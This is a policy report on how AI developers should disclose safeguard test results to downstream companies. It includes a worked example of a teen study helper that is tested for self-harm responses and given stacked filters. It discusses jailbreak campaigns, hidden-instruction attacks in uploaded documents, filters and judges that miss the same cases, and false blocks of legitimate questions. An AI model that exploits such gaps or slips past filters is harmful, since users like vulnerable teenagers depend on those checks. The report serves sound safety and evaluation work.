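Developers should first list suitable and unsuitable uses, and give a reason for each warning. The warning "Not for medical use" would rule out a study app as well as a hospital's prescribing system, so many customers would probably ignore it. It would be more useful to warn that the model gives a harmful answer to about one drug-dose question in 700, so a clinician must check any dose before someone acts on it. Customers could then see that a study app might be acceptable with a dose check, but an unsupervised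 prescribing system would not be.

The developer should also name the exact version and configuration it tested, including the interface, system prompt, filters, tools, reasoning setting and any fallback model. Without these details, a company building on the API might rely on results from the chat app, where Fable 5.1 failed on harmful requests far less often. Shared names for safeguards would make developers' descriptions easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum offers a set of names sorted by function, although it does not say which combination of safeguards works best.

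Customers need results both with and without safeguards, partly because their platform may not offer the developer's filters. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows why, using four models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o answered half of them and o1 answered fewer than 15%. A customer who saw only the knowledge scores would think the two models equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also answered fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, but it got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. A customer who saw only the refusal results would therefore miss that o1 would probably be more dangerous than Gemini if jailbroken. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough to get past the filters, but a developer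 could measure it directly.

Each result needs a sample size and a bound or margin of error, because no failures in 50 prompts is much weaker evidence than no failures in 5,000. For attack campaigns, the developer should give the number of independent campaigns, the hours spent, and the testers' skill and knowledge of the safeguards. A developer could also use Kaur's calculations to work out before a test which claim it can support, then print that claim next to the result.

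Customers also need to know the rate of false blocks in their own subject. A filter that blocks 0.05% of all traffic may block several percent of nursing students' questions, and the customer has to decide what its app will do when a question is blocked.

The list of known weaknesses should include the subjects and languages in which the safeguards work badly, the classes of attack that still succeed, and anything the developer didn't test. Timm and colleagues point out that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model whose safeguards are weak in those areas is likely to have weak safeguards elsewhere too. But a good result on biological weapons is poor evidence that the safeguards against fraud or self-harm work. Customers also shouldn't treat a missing result as a pass.

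The developer should list the protections it leaves to the customer. Otherwise each side may assume that the other checks users' ages, reads the misuse alerts or keeps backups.

Finally, developers should tell customers how they will announce changes. SecureBio found that models' BioTIER scores change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers are modifying safeguards on live systems. A company that tested its app on Monday may have a different filter by Thursday. Developers can't always give advance notice, because they have to repair serious jailbreaks quickly, but they can tell customers the same day and give the changed system a new version number.

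### A filled-in example

Larch 3 is an invented model, and all the figures are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Larch 3, build 3.0.4, 4 November 2026 |
| Configuration tested | Public API, no system prompt, reasoning on, no fallback model. Input and output filters on unless stated. English only |
| Suitable uses | Tutoring, drafting, searching a company's own documents |
| Unsuitable uses | Choosing drug doses without a clinician's check; deleting files or making payments without a person's approval |
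| Dangerous knowledge, all safeguards off | 260 of 400 specialist virology questions right (65%). Virologists averaged 40% |
| Harmful chemical and biological requests, no jailbreak | Filters off: 48 of 600 answered (8%). Filters on: 0 of 600 (95% upper bound 0.5%) |
| Attack campaigns | Six experts working separately for 40 hours each, with full knowledge of the safeguards. One found a universal jailbreak (at least 75% of requests) after 31 hours. After the repair, 3 of 100 new variants still worked |
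| Accidents | 3 harmful answers to 2,000 questions about adult drug doses (0.15%, 95% upper bound 0.39%) |
| False blocks | 36 of 1,200 legitimate medical and biology questions (3%), including 19 of the 100 on toxicology |
| Known weaknesses | Instructions hidden in documents worked in 9 of 50 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The model refuses less reliably in very long conversations |
| Not tested | Children's doses, other languages, fine-tuned versions, cloud platforms |
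| The customer must add | Safety instructions (template supplied), a dose check, backups, approval for destructive actions, and a person who reads misuse alerts |
| Changes | Email 14 days before any planned change to the model, filters or default settings, and on the same day for an urgent repair. Each change gets a new build number and new results for the affected tests |

Based on this page, the nursing company should expect the model to answer about 8% of harmful requests like these if its cloud platform doesn't offer Larch's filters, even though the developer found no failures with the filters on. The company's own requirement allows one harmful answer in 2,000 dose questions, and Larch gave three. The test also left out children's doses, so the company needs its own dose check in any case. About 20% of its toxicology students' questions would be blocked, compared with about 1.5% in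 the other subjects.

The page leaves out the 600 harmful requests and the method behind the jailbreak. The company can make all of these decisions without them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that plan to build it into their own AI systems enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The quote comes from the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The developer may protect trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Developers also don't owe this information to a hospital that buys a finished app and builds nothing itself.

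The minimum contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page include no test results or description of safeguards, even though a filter that often fails seems to be a limitation. They cover intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, integration and training data. The closest item is the acceptable use policy, which states what a customer's users may not do but doesn't show how well any safeguard stops them.

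Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks which details go to downstream companies and which go only to authorities that request them. The nursing company would learn roughly how many parameters the model has and which kinds of AI system it suits. A developer could complete every field meant for downstream companies without revealing whether the model has an output filter.

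The code's *Transparency Chapter* also lets customers request additional information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The nursing company could use this to ask how often the filters miss harmful requests on its platform. A developer might reply that the answer is a trade secret or that the company doesn't need it, and the code doesn't settle whether safeguard results count as necessary information. A specific written question is still worth sending, because either an answer or a refusal would be useful information.

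In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Grok's developer, listed as xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it hasn't made the 14-day promise and must show another way that it meets the transparency rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

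The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, asks for evidence of safeguard strength. Developers must test their safeguards under attack and compare the risk with and without them. They must also describe the safeguards' limitations and explain how the safeguards differ between versions of the model. This information is close to what a downstream company needs, but the full report goes to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the developer may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

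California's SB 53 relies more on publication. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before deploying the model. The law firm ZwillGen lists the release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses among the report's contents, and notes that a substantially modified model needs a new report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce such risks, with redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A summary might mention a safeguard test, but the law doesn't require developers to report a failure rate. Because the law concerns catastrophes, it also doesn't cover errors such as a wrong drug dose.

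Small developers may escape the closest scrutiny. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models could pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this might require another law.

| Item | EU documents for downstream companies | California's public report |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and unsuitable uses | Yes | Yes |
| Version | Yes | Yes, with a new report after a substantial change |
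| Configuration tested | No | No |
| Results with and without safeguards | No | No, though large developers summarise their risk assessments |
| Sample sizes and bounds | No | No |
| False blocks | No | No |
| Known weaknesses | Only through the general duty to explain limitations | Not as a separate item |
| What the customer must add | Technical requirements for integration, but no safeguards | No |
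| Notice of changes | Updated documents, with no fixed notice period | A new report after a substantial change |

Retraining a filter might not count as a substantial change to the model, so a developer could follow California's rules even if the filter suddenly began wrongly blocking twice as many of its customers' requests.

### Three proposals for better reports

GovAI's seven recommendations come closest to the list above, although they cover only biological misuse. GovAI recommends that developers report separate results for each configuration and rates of false blocks, as well as how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. A customer could then tell a jailbreak that produces nonsense from one that produces expert help.

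GovAI also wants developers to state how their safeguards will strengthen as a model's uplift increases within a capability tier. One model may have barely reached the tier's threshold while another is far above it, and if both have the same safeguards, the more capable one poses more remaining risk. GovAI also wants developers to report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. It recommends giving vetted researchers access to the model with fewer restrictions and adding oversight to compensate.

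Developers could also publish a composite "safeguard level" for the whole system, including account checks and monitoring, which today's evaluations mostly leave out. A single level would be easy for a small company to use, but a product with strong filters and weak account checks might get the same level as one with weak filters and strong account checks. The developer should therefore publish the separate results next to the level.

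*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. Under the checklist, a developer should state, among other things, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times it ran the test, and how the automated grader compared with people or other graders. Such details can change what a score means. For example, OpenAI turned a public multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols into open-ended questions, which made it harder and more realistic. Anyone who didn't know about the change might compare the new score with older ones and underestimate the model.

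Some other questions concern the developer's judgement: what result would have changed its conclusion, whether it wrote that down before the test, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues note that evaluators often work under intense time pressure, which increases the risk of errors. A customer who knew that staff had only two days to study the results could allow for that risk.

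STREAM covers the quality of the report, so a developer could meet every requirement with a badly designed test. It could also meet them with a model that has no safeguards, as long as the developer said that none were active.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* mainly concerns who should receive each kind of information. Its public tier includes an outline of the evaluation methods, the main findings, the study's limitations, and the general risk level before and after safeguards.

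| | GovAI | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safeguards against biological misuse | Tests of chemical and biological capability | Biological safety tests of all kinds |
| Safeguard strength | How easy the safeguards are to bypass, and what the model can do afterwards | Only which safeguards were active | Risk level before and after safeguards; specific weaknesses stay private |
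| Comparing and checking results | Shared benchmarks, with results for each type of biological risk | Number of questions and runs, uncertainty, grading, human comparison | Outline of methods, one example question, limitations |
| Configuration | Separate results for each major one | Exact version and active safeguards | Model name, with exceptions for sensitive results |
| False blocks | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

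The proposals fit together fairly well. A developer could use GovAI's list to decide what to measure, STREAM's list to describe the tests, and the Forum's tiers to decide what to withhold. The combination would still leave out accidents and any statement of what the customer has to add.

### Checking recent system cards

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains much more than the EU's form or California's report requires. The nursing company would still have several questions after reading it.

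| Item | What Anthropic reports | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Separate results for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai | Results with its own prompt, which it has to produce itself |
| With and without safeguards | Hidden-instruction attacks with and without probes. The tests of harmful requests leave out the production filters | The same harmful requests with the filters on |
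| Sample sizes and bounds | Numbers of attacks and scenarios, and margins of error for sensitive conversations | Results for the language its students use, because the headline figure combines seven |
| False blocks | 0% of legitimate requests on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, again without the production filters | The rate with the filters on, in medicine and biology |
| Known weaknesses | Several, including the attacks that succeeded through the fallback model | Whether its own platform uses that fallback |
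| What to add | Advice to write safety instructions like those in claude.ai | A list of the other checks that Anthropic leaves to customers |

The false-block figures are the easiest to misread. A filter blocked the student's question about prions, so a test without filters would have recorded no problem. The nursing company also can't tell from Anthropic's separate comparison of false blocks across Anthropic's own models how many of its students' questions the filters will block.

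The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a similar problem. The participants in its bacteriophage exercise used Mythos, so a Fable customer can't learn from their results how much help the filters would block. The card also leaves cheema's question about test awareness largely unanswered.

A biology teacher reading the technical report on the model Beam would want to know how often the model refuses legitimate questions. Its refusal rate for harmful requests doesn't show this.

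The main gap in both of Anthropic's cards is that Anthropic tested the model alone, while customers buy the model with filters. Developers have good reason to test the model alone, because filters can hide what it would do if they failed. But the developer is usually the only one with permission to attack the model and filters together.

System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced the August change to Fable 5's biology filter in a separate post, so a customer who had read only the launch documents would have had outdated information about false blocks. Developers could solve this by publishing a dated page of current results and keeping the old results available.

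### Who should see what

Some of this information could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends sharing a detail more widely only when there is high confidence that it is safe to do so. Under its recommendations, full threat models and detailed methods go to a middle tier of trusted experts, other developers and government agencies. Specific weaknesses and private test sets go only to those who need them to make a decision, which can include the company that deploys the model.

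The case for narrower disclosure is strongest for working jailbreaks. In the Larch example, an expert needed 31 hours to find one, but anyone who read the method could use it in minutes. The same goes for test requests. Even a summary can reveal too much, as with the theme that Marshall and colleagues left unnamed. The Forum also warns that publicity about a dangerous possibility can attract people who would not otherwise have thought of it.

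McCaslin and colleagues argue for wider disclosure partly by pointing to other industries. Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients continued to take it. In both cases, outsiders relied on evidence that the company controlled. AI developers also gain from favourable results, and a customer can't tell whether a developer withheld a detail for safety or out of embarrassment.

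Much of this disagreement depends on what attackers can discover without help. An attacker can learn that a model answers a lot of chemical weapons requests by sending a few dozen of them, but an honest customer who did the same would break the developer's rules. Keeping broad failure rates secret therefore hides them mainly from people who follow the rules. The developer should publish those rates and withhold whatever is hard to find but easy to use, such as a jailbreak or a narrow gap in a filter.

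The Forum's advice on naming models is harder to apply. It accepts naming a model that is already public, partly because outside experts can then help to repair it, but advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness if that could significantly increase biological risks. FAR.AI's leaderboard names weak models and estimates the cost of breaking them, which gives attackers a reason to choose those models but also puts pressure on the developers and warns their customers. The benefit of naming a model probably outweighs the harm when other companies have already learned to fix the weakness, but a delay makes more sense for a new flaw that nobody can repair yet.

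Customers under contract need more information than the public, but developers shouldn't give them anything that would be dangerous if it leaked. Almost anyone with a payment card can open an account, so a confidentiality clause is weak protection against a determined attacker. If hidden instructions in uploaded documents can hijack Larch, the nursing company needs to know which configurations are affected and that it should switch off uploads until the developer fixes the problem, but it doesn't need the wording of the attack.

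| Information | Public | Customers under contract | Governments and independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates by broad subject, sample sizes, false blocks | Yes | Yes, for their own configuration | Yes, with the underlying data |
| Expert effort needed to break the safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, with logs of the campaigns |
| Safeguards in use | The kinds of safeguard | What each one covers and how to switch it on | Detailed design and thresholds |
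| Test requests | A few harmless examples | Harmless examples from their field | The full set, under strict security |
| Unrepaired weakness | A general description after the repair | Affected configurations and temporary precautions, at once | The method, at once |
| Working jailbreak | No | No | Only those who need it to test or repair the system |

Governments need the sensitive details because they may have to act on them. SecureBio credits Anthropic with letting selected companies and agencies use Mythos Preview early, which gave defenders time to find and repair exposed systems. But this depended on one company's choice. If developers routinely gave governments a report that included comparisons with weaker models, officials could judge more quickly how much a jailbreak added to what people could already do with those models.

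Sharing working jailbreaks with government agencies also carries risks. Each agency that stores one is another place it could be stolen from. A developer may also be less frank with a government that can take its product off the market. An independent body could hold the most dangerous material and give officials access when they need it, although the developer would have to trust that body too.

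McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in their report, so that the public can benefit from evidence it can't see. The statement should explain what the body checked. "We have seen the test requests" is much weaker than "we reran a random tenth of the test and got the same results".

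The developer also needs to set a date for releasing the information it withholds. The Forum suggests that information about a weakness could be shared more widely once the weakness is repaired or after a fixed period, such as 12 months. A year is too long for customers to wait for even a general description. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by 9 November, so a customer might stop using a model before learning about its weakness.

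## Judging whether a model suits a given use

A developer reports results from its own tests, and a company using the model has to work out what those results mean for its own users. For example, a second invented company wants to offer teenagers a study helper built on someone else's model. Its figures below are also invented. It expects 200,000 conversations a month, most of them about homework and 1%, or 2,000, touching on self-harm.

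### From the developer's result to a monthly number

Before looking at any results, the company works with a clinician to define two kinds of failure. A harmful reply encourages self-harm or explains how to do it. A missed warning is a reply that continues with the homework even though the student has hinted at being in danger. The company decides to accept at most two harmful replies and ten missed warnings a month. Two harmful replies to teenagers is still a bad outcome, but no test can show that there will be none. Even showing that there will be fewer than one a year would take about 72,000 relevant test prompts without a harmful reply.

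The developer reports no harmful replies to 520 relevant prompts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.57%, which allows up to about 11 harmful replies a month among the 2,000 relevant conversations.

The company then sends 2,995 prompts of its own through the finished app, with its system prompt and the developer's filters in place, and finds no harmful replies. That lowers the bound to 0.1%, or about two a month, which just meets the limit. If the company's grader misses the same share of failures as FAR.AI's did, the bound rises to 2.6 a month, and the company would need about 3,900 prompts with no harmful replies to bring it back to two.

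The developer also reports that its filters wrongly block 1% of legitimate conversations. At that rate, they would block about 1,980 of this company's other 198,000 conversations each month, perhaps including some in which students ask about the deaths in *Romeo and Juliet*.

### Hints, refusals and pushback

Both bounds apply only if the test prompts resemble the conversations students will have. If all the prompts so far were single messages that mention self-harm openly, the tests have not covered a teenager who only hints at it, turns down help, or keeps pressing after the model declines a request.

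*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on such conversations. Clinicians wrote 106 situations, and a language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When a chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. They ran every conversation with and without a system prompt that gave the user's age range and instructions for keeping teenagers safe.

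The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence on the chatbot fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Mock and colleagues counted a situation as failed if the model failed in any version of it, so these rates aren't shares of conversations. No real teenagers took part, and the automated judge agreed only moderately with clinicians on how to score the relevant replies. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a line in its system prompt will make the model respond to indirect signs of suicide risk.

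The study is a good template for a local test. The company and its clinician write 400 varied conversations in which the student only hints at danger, and the model misses the warning in 60 of them (15%). If 300 of the 2,000 relevant conversations each month contain only such hints, the company can expect about 45 missed warnings a month, far above its limit of ten. Testing more prompts that mention self-harm openly would not have revealed this problem.

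### Adding a second filter

The company considers a second filter that reads the whole conversation. When the filter detects danger, it replaces the model's reply with a clinician-written one that includes a helpline number. The supplier says the filter catches 80% of dangerous conversations.

That may be optimistic. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the purpose-built filters Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, respectively. General filters can do especially badly with young users. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on conversations between young people and chatbots, using a score that combines missed risks and false alarms (1 is perfect). The general filters scored between 0.09 and 0.73, while a filter trained on such conversations scored 0.88. Part of its lead probably comes from training on data similar to the test data.

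Even if the 80% is right, it is an average over all dangerous conversations. The company needs to know what share of the model's own failures the filter catches, and these failures are probably the harder cases.

| Share of the model's failures that the filter catches | Harmful replies left, of 11 | Missed warnings left, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, if the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's | about 2 | 9 |
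| 40%, if they partly overlap | about 7 | 27 |
| None, if the filter misses all the same cases | 11 | 45 |

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 dangerous actions by software agents. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses had been unrelated. The second judge therefore caught only about half of what the first had missed, although it caught nearly 90% of the actions overall.

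A set of fixed text rules combined much better with a judge. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were unrelated. Rules may be less useful for a teenager's hints, which often contain no word that a rule could match. In Yang's test, the rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they weren't designed for.

Using more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), many of the high-risk errors made by groups of three models were shared by all three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, are more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models are also more likely to share mistakes, so two excellent models may be a worse pair than their separate scores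 suggest.

The simplest way to measure the overlap is to run each candidate filter on the 60 conversations the model got wrong. Filter A, from the model's developer, catches 15 of them. Filter B, which another company trained on teenagers' conversations, catches 42 (70%). Both catch 80% in their suppliers' tests, but A would leave about 34 missed warnings a month and B about 14. If the model had made no mistakes in the local test, the company could have tried the filters on a weaker model's mistakes, although those might be easier to catch.

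Adding filter B increases false blocks. If it also stops 1% of ordinary conversations, and its errors are unrelated to those of the developer's filters, false blocks rise from 1,980 to about 3,940 a month. Two filters that make different mistakes therefore give more protection but also block more homework questions.

The harm from a false block depends on what the student sees. *CR4T* (2026) found that refusals made up a much larger share of chatbots' failures with adolescents than openly unsafe replies did. A blank refusal may harm a student who is in danger. *EGS* (2026) proposes responding to risk in stages instead of just blocking. If the signs of risk are weak, the study helper could answer the homework question and also ask how the student is. It could replace the whole reply only when the signs are strong.

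### The decision

The company has five options, and different evidence points to each.

| Decision | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Use the model as offered | The finished app meets every limit in local tests, with tolerable false blocks |
| Restrict the use | Most failures occur in one feature, subject, age group or language that the company can do without |
| Add safeguards | The failures affect something the company needs, and a second layer catches most of this model's own misses |
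| Choose another model | Another model does clearly better on the same conversations without blocking many more legitimate ones |
| Decline | No affordable combination meets the limits, or nobody is available to act on urgent alerts |

Changing the model can greatly change the failure rate. In Mock and colleagues' study, rates without the teen-aware prompt ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the prompt, Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate, at 7.5%. Because the prompt can change which model does best, a company should compare models using its own system prompt. The invented company tries one alternative, which misses only 8% of the hints but blocks 4% of ordinary conversations, or 7,920 a month, and decides to keep its original model.

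With filter B alone, the 14 missed warnings would still exceed the limit. The company expects half of the hints to come from a free-chat feature that accounts for few of the conversations. Without that feature, it expects about seven missed warnings a month, so it decides to launch with filter B and without free chat.

The margin is thin. The 15% and the 70% both come from small samples, and the pessimistic ends of their ranges give about 12 missed warnings a month. The company should treat the launch as provisional and bring back free chat only if later evidence supports it.

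### What to monitor after launch

Reading random conversations is a poor way to check the estimate. If seven missed warnings are scattered among nearly 200,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 3.5% chance of containing any of them.

The company can improve its odds of finding a missed warning by running filter B a second time at a more sensitive setting and using the results only to choose conversations for people to read. Suppose this picks out 4,000 conversations that the normal settings let through, including five of the seven missed warnings. Reading a random 1,000 of those gives about a 76% chance of finding at least one of the five. The company should also read a few conversations outside the 4,000. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two models agree, nothing is flagged, even if both are wrong.

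Other numbers can show that the original decision no longer holds. If the share of conversations about self-harm rises from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures doubles even though the model hasn't changed. The company should track false blocks, complaints from students and schools, and how long staff take to respond to an alert. It also has to tell students that people may read their conversations.

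The company should write down in advance what it will do about bad results. For example, one confirmed harmful reply might require a review within a day, and a third in the same month might require switching off the helper. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who asked colleagues whether they would withdraw their product if it scored badly and got no answer.

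### What to require in the contract

The contract should name the version and filters that the company tested, and require the provider to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for a retest. Providers may not do these things otherwise. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no system for numbering or tracking versions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), some providers switch to weaker models when their systems are overloaded, without telling users.

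The company should also ask that every reply include the name of the model that wrote it. Yang requested one model and later found that another had answered 50 of 112 batches of questions. In 36 of those batches, the recorded model name was the only sign of the switch.

The contract should also allow the company to run self-harm tests without losing its account, and should provide a contact who responds quickly to serious failures. It should state who can store and read the students' conversations, and let the company leave without penalty if an update makes the app fail its tests.

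A small customer probably can't negotiate all this with a large developer, but it can still compare developers' standard terms. If a developer won't promise notice of changes, the customer should budget for more frequent tests or choose another supplier.

### How downstream companies choose and test models

Few companies seem to work this systematically. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly other companies' models. Twelve described starting with informal "vibe checks", trying some prompts to see whether the answers feel right. Some used public leaderboards to narrow the choice of model, but one interviewee called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product. One interviewee said that some teams launch without any evaluation.

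Seventeen of the 19 had trouble using test results to make improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the model, the prompt or the document search had caused a bad answer. The study helper's developers could reduce this problem by changing one part at a time and rerunning the same conversations.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 developers and surveyed another 86. They found that developers did the least checking when choosing a model. Only five interviewees described looking into a model's safety information, and eight relied on their model suppliers to follow good safety practice.

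The survey respondents rated poor documentation and a lack of staff as their biggest difficulties (both 4.26 out of 5). One interviewee complained that public benchmarks often don't match the project's task. Another said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Respondents rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of eight safety concerns, but it played a part in 30.9% of the 874 public incidents that Gao and colleagues analysed. Confiding in a homework app, for example, may be a use its makers didn't plan for.

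Companies that serve schools may be more careful. For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed six education technology providers, each with at least 10,000 active student users. The providers used filters and human moderators, and several limited what the model could do. One described retesting its prompts and filters repeatedly in case the developer had changed the model. The researchers also interviewed 23 educators, some of whom worried that students would tell a chatbot about abuse instead of an adult who could help. A study helper could therefore pass every test of its replies even if a student who told it about abuse never got help from an adult.

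Part of the problem is that nobody is clearly responsible for providing the missing information. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, interviewed 17 people who document models on open platforms and found no clear norms about who should describe the risks of a particular use. In 2024, CDT and Data & Society, two US non-profits, asked the US government to recommend that developers explain how easily safeguards break when a customer adapts a model, and that they supply or point to tools for testing it.

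These studies are small, and most of the interviews took place between late 2023 and mid-2025. They show what kinds of difficulty companies have, but not how common each one is today.

### Whether small firms can do this

Most small companies have no clinician or statistician on staff. In the example, computing might cost a few hundred dollars, but ten days of a clinician's time could cost $8,000. Respondents to Gao and colleagues' survey also rated the lack of staff as a bigger difficulty than the lack of money and time. It would be unreasonable to expect thousands of small firms each to invent a self-harm test.

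They could share tests instead. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source suicide-risk test that its makers checked by having clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations. Mock and colleagues have published their scoring rules, prompts and methods, though not their full scenarios. Singapore's government technology agency tested two public chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports that the agency then began building a central testing service for all its product teams. An association of schools or small software firms could do the same.

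Shared results can also help a company choose which models to test, as *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests for banks. Each company still has to run the shared test on its own finished app, and the organisers need to keep some of the test conversations private, as SecureBio does with BioTIER.

Certification would move more of the work to specialists. Gao and colleagues propose a light, largely automated scheme with several tiers, so buyers could see what level of safety requirements a product has met. The scheme would suit a small firm buying a finished study helper better than one building its own, because a certificate for the underlying model wouldn't cover what the builder adds. A team can also earn a certificate for good procedure instead of good results. For example, the assessment in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) grades a team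 on how many models it compared and whether it justified its choice. That would discourage careless selection, but a team could score well and still choose a model that misses hints.

Another reply is to make developers liable for some of the harm. A developer can run one large test and spread the cost over thousands of customers, so it can often find a weakness more cheaply than they can. Terms like those of AWS currently make the customer responsible for the model's outputs, which weakens the developer's incentive to look for weaknesses. But the developer doesn't know that a customer's users are 14 or what the customer's system prompt tells the model. If developers were liable for all of the harm, they might ban products for teenagers.

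A fairer division of liability would hold the developer responsible for misleading test results, undisclosed weaknesses and unannounced changes, and the customer responsible for what it adds and for ignoring known risks. Small customers would need to run fewer tests of the model, but they would still have to check that the finished app suits their users.

A firm that can't manage even a shared test has the cheaper option of having the model write exercises and explanations in advance, and showing them to students only after a person has checked them. Some of the providers in Harvey and colleagues' study already did this.
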